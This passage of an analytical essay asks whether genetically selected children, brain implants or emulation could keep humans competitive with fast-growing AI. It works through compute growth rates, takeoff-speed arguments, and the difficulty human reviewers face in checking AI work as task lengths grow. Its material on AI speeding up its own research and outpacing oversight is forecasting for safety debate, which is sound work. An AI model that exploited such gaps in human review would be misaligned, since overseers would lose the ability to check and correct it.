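Growth will probably slow before then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending was rising fourfold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring it above $10 trillion a year, about a third of US economic output. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth in chip sales is slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

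A slowdown would postpone the ceiling, but it would also make AI's lead smaller when the selected children grew up. If computing power grew by an average of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, it would still increase about 4,000-fold by the time a child born in 2027 turned 18, while the child's advantage would still be a few IQ points. Reaching the ceiling would not let people catch up either, since AI would keep the computing power it had already gained.

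### Horses, cyborgs and slow takeoffs

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year the Model T appeared. They accept that a cyborg horse could in principle match a racing car, but argue that nobody could have built one before cars became fast, even with a head start of up to 20 years.

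The growth rates support their conclusion about timing, since 20 years is barely enough time for one generation of selected children to grow up. The analogy is weaker as a guide to what people should do. Unlike horses, which had no say in whether anyone built cars, people decide how fast to develop AI and what to use it for.

Shulman (2023) argues in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* that enhancement could not keep people competitive with human-level AI for more than a few weeks or months. AI would keep improving while brains stayed much the same, so in any combination of the two, the AI would soon do nearly everything.

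A simple calculation shows why an advantage would be so brief. If an enhancement is worth as much as multiplying an AI's compute by g, and compute grows by r orders of magnitude a year, the advantage lasts

log₁₀(g) / r years.

An advantage equivalent to doubling compute would last five months if growth were 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and nine months if it were 0.4. An advantage equivalent to a tenfold increase would last between 1.4 and 2.5 years. Shulman's "weeks" would require much faster growth, which could happen if AI took over AI research. At ten times the faster rate, an advantage equivalent to a doubling would last about two weeks.

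There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of the estimate as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how strong the case is.

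In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that AI is unlikely to go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilization within days. He thinks brains already use computation efficiently, so a sudden leap would need far more hardware, and new chips take months or years to arrive. He estimated that the roughly one million high-end GPUs then in existence could together perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. Training a human-level AI might take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and each further level of ability perhaps ten times more.

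Hardware has since weakened that constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data center has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, which at full speed could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a day. One site can therefore do more than Cannell thought the whole world could. Even at the top of his range, it would need about eight days for a training run one level above human.

A shortage of computing for experiments could still limit growth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing would prevent AI researchers from speeding up progress, but says such a bottleneck could still appear later. Even if Cannell is right, people would not have enough time to catch up. A ten-year takeoff would be slow by the standards of this debate, but the selected children would still be in primary school when it ended.

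### Would merging solve the timing problem?

People who expect to merge with AI can reasonably reply to these comparisons that a person linked to an AI would benefit from every improvement in it, so the brain itself would not have to improve as fast as the AI.

The link would still improve slowly. If the number of channels doubled every 3.6 years, the fastest rate in the table for recording neurons, an implant with 1,024 channels would have about 22,000 after 16 years and 270,000 after 29. Computing power would increase about 300 billion-fold over each period, at the growth rate the central example pairs with it. More channels might not help much, since Shulman thinks the bottleneck is how fast people think, not how fast they communicate.

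Shulman also sees a danger in using implants to control advanced AI. People would be unwise to give an AI they did not trust access to their brains, and a trustworthy AI could understand them well enough through speech.

### If AI development slowed down

Enhanced humans have the best chance of keeping pace if governments or companies slow AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares favor research on enhancement but say it is no substitute for halting AI development. A halt would need to last about 25 years for children selected at its start to become scientists, and longer if researchers first had to develop more powerful methods such as repeated selection.

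A partial slowdown would help less. If hardware growth fell to 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, or 26%, computing power would still grow about 300-fold in 25 years. Limits on chips alone might also fail, because researchers could keep improving the software. Forethought describes a feedback loop that could continue without new chips, in which AI designs better training methods.

Given enough time, even modest selection could produce many more exceptionally able people. Raising a group's average IQ by 7 points, with the same spread, would increase the share above 145 from one in 740 to about one in 180. Among the roughly 94,000 American babies born through IVF each year, the number above 145 would rise from about 130 to 530, assuming their average would otherwise be 100. A gain of 50 points, which would require repeated selection or something similar, would put about 63% of those babies above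 145. People this able might help make AI safe, but some would probably work on making it more powerful.

Shulman suggests that brain-computer interfaces could also help verify an AI treaty. If a device could reliably show whether someone was telling the truth, American and Chinese leaders could use it to check each other's commitments. Such a device would make it easier to agree on a slowdown, but no implant can do this today.

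### If AI speeds up neuroscience

AI could shorten the research behind an enhancement much more than the human trials or years of growing up that follow. Suppose an implant needs four years of design and six years of human trials. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the total would fall from 10 years to 6.4. With embryo selection, even if the research were instant, the children would still take about two decades to grow up.

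It is unclear how much AI would speed up even the research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it automated AI research, but questions whether a large supply of expert AI workers would be enough to produce other advanced technologies within a few years. Neuroscientists also need animals, microscopes, surgery and time to observe the results.

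Whole brain emulation would benefit most from advanced AI, because software could do most of the development work and an emulation would not need to grow up. Shulman expects advanced AI to develop emulation quickly and thinks it a promising project for early human-level systems. People could then catch up after falling behind, but only if they still controlled the AI that developed emulation.

### If people only need to direct AI

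People who direct AI mainly have to judge its work, and AI is still weakest where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated some newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

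Reviewers could not keep up just by reading faster. Suppose a reviewer has one hour to check a task that would have taken a person 27 hours. If task lengths keep growing tenfold a year, the same hour would have to cover 270 hours of work after one year. Doubling the reviewer's speed would offset only 3.6 months of that growth. Reviewers would need methods that reduce the work of checking, such as breaking tasks into parts that other programs can test.

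Shulman thinks enhancement would be valuable mainly because it could help people make better early decisions, such as how to align the first human-level AI systems with human goals. A slightly wiser decision about whether to release a dangerous system could matter for decades, even if the people who made it were far less capable than AI a year later. But enhanced people would need to be adults with the authority to decide before that system was ready, which on current trends rules out children selected today.
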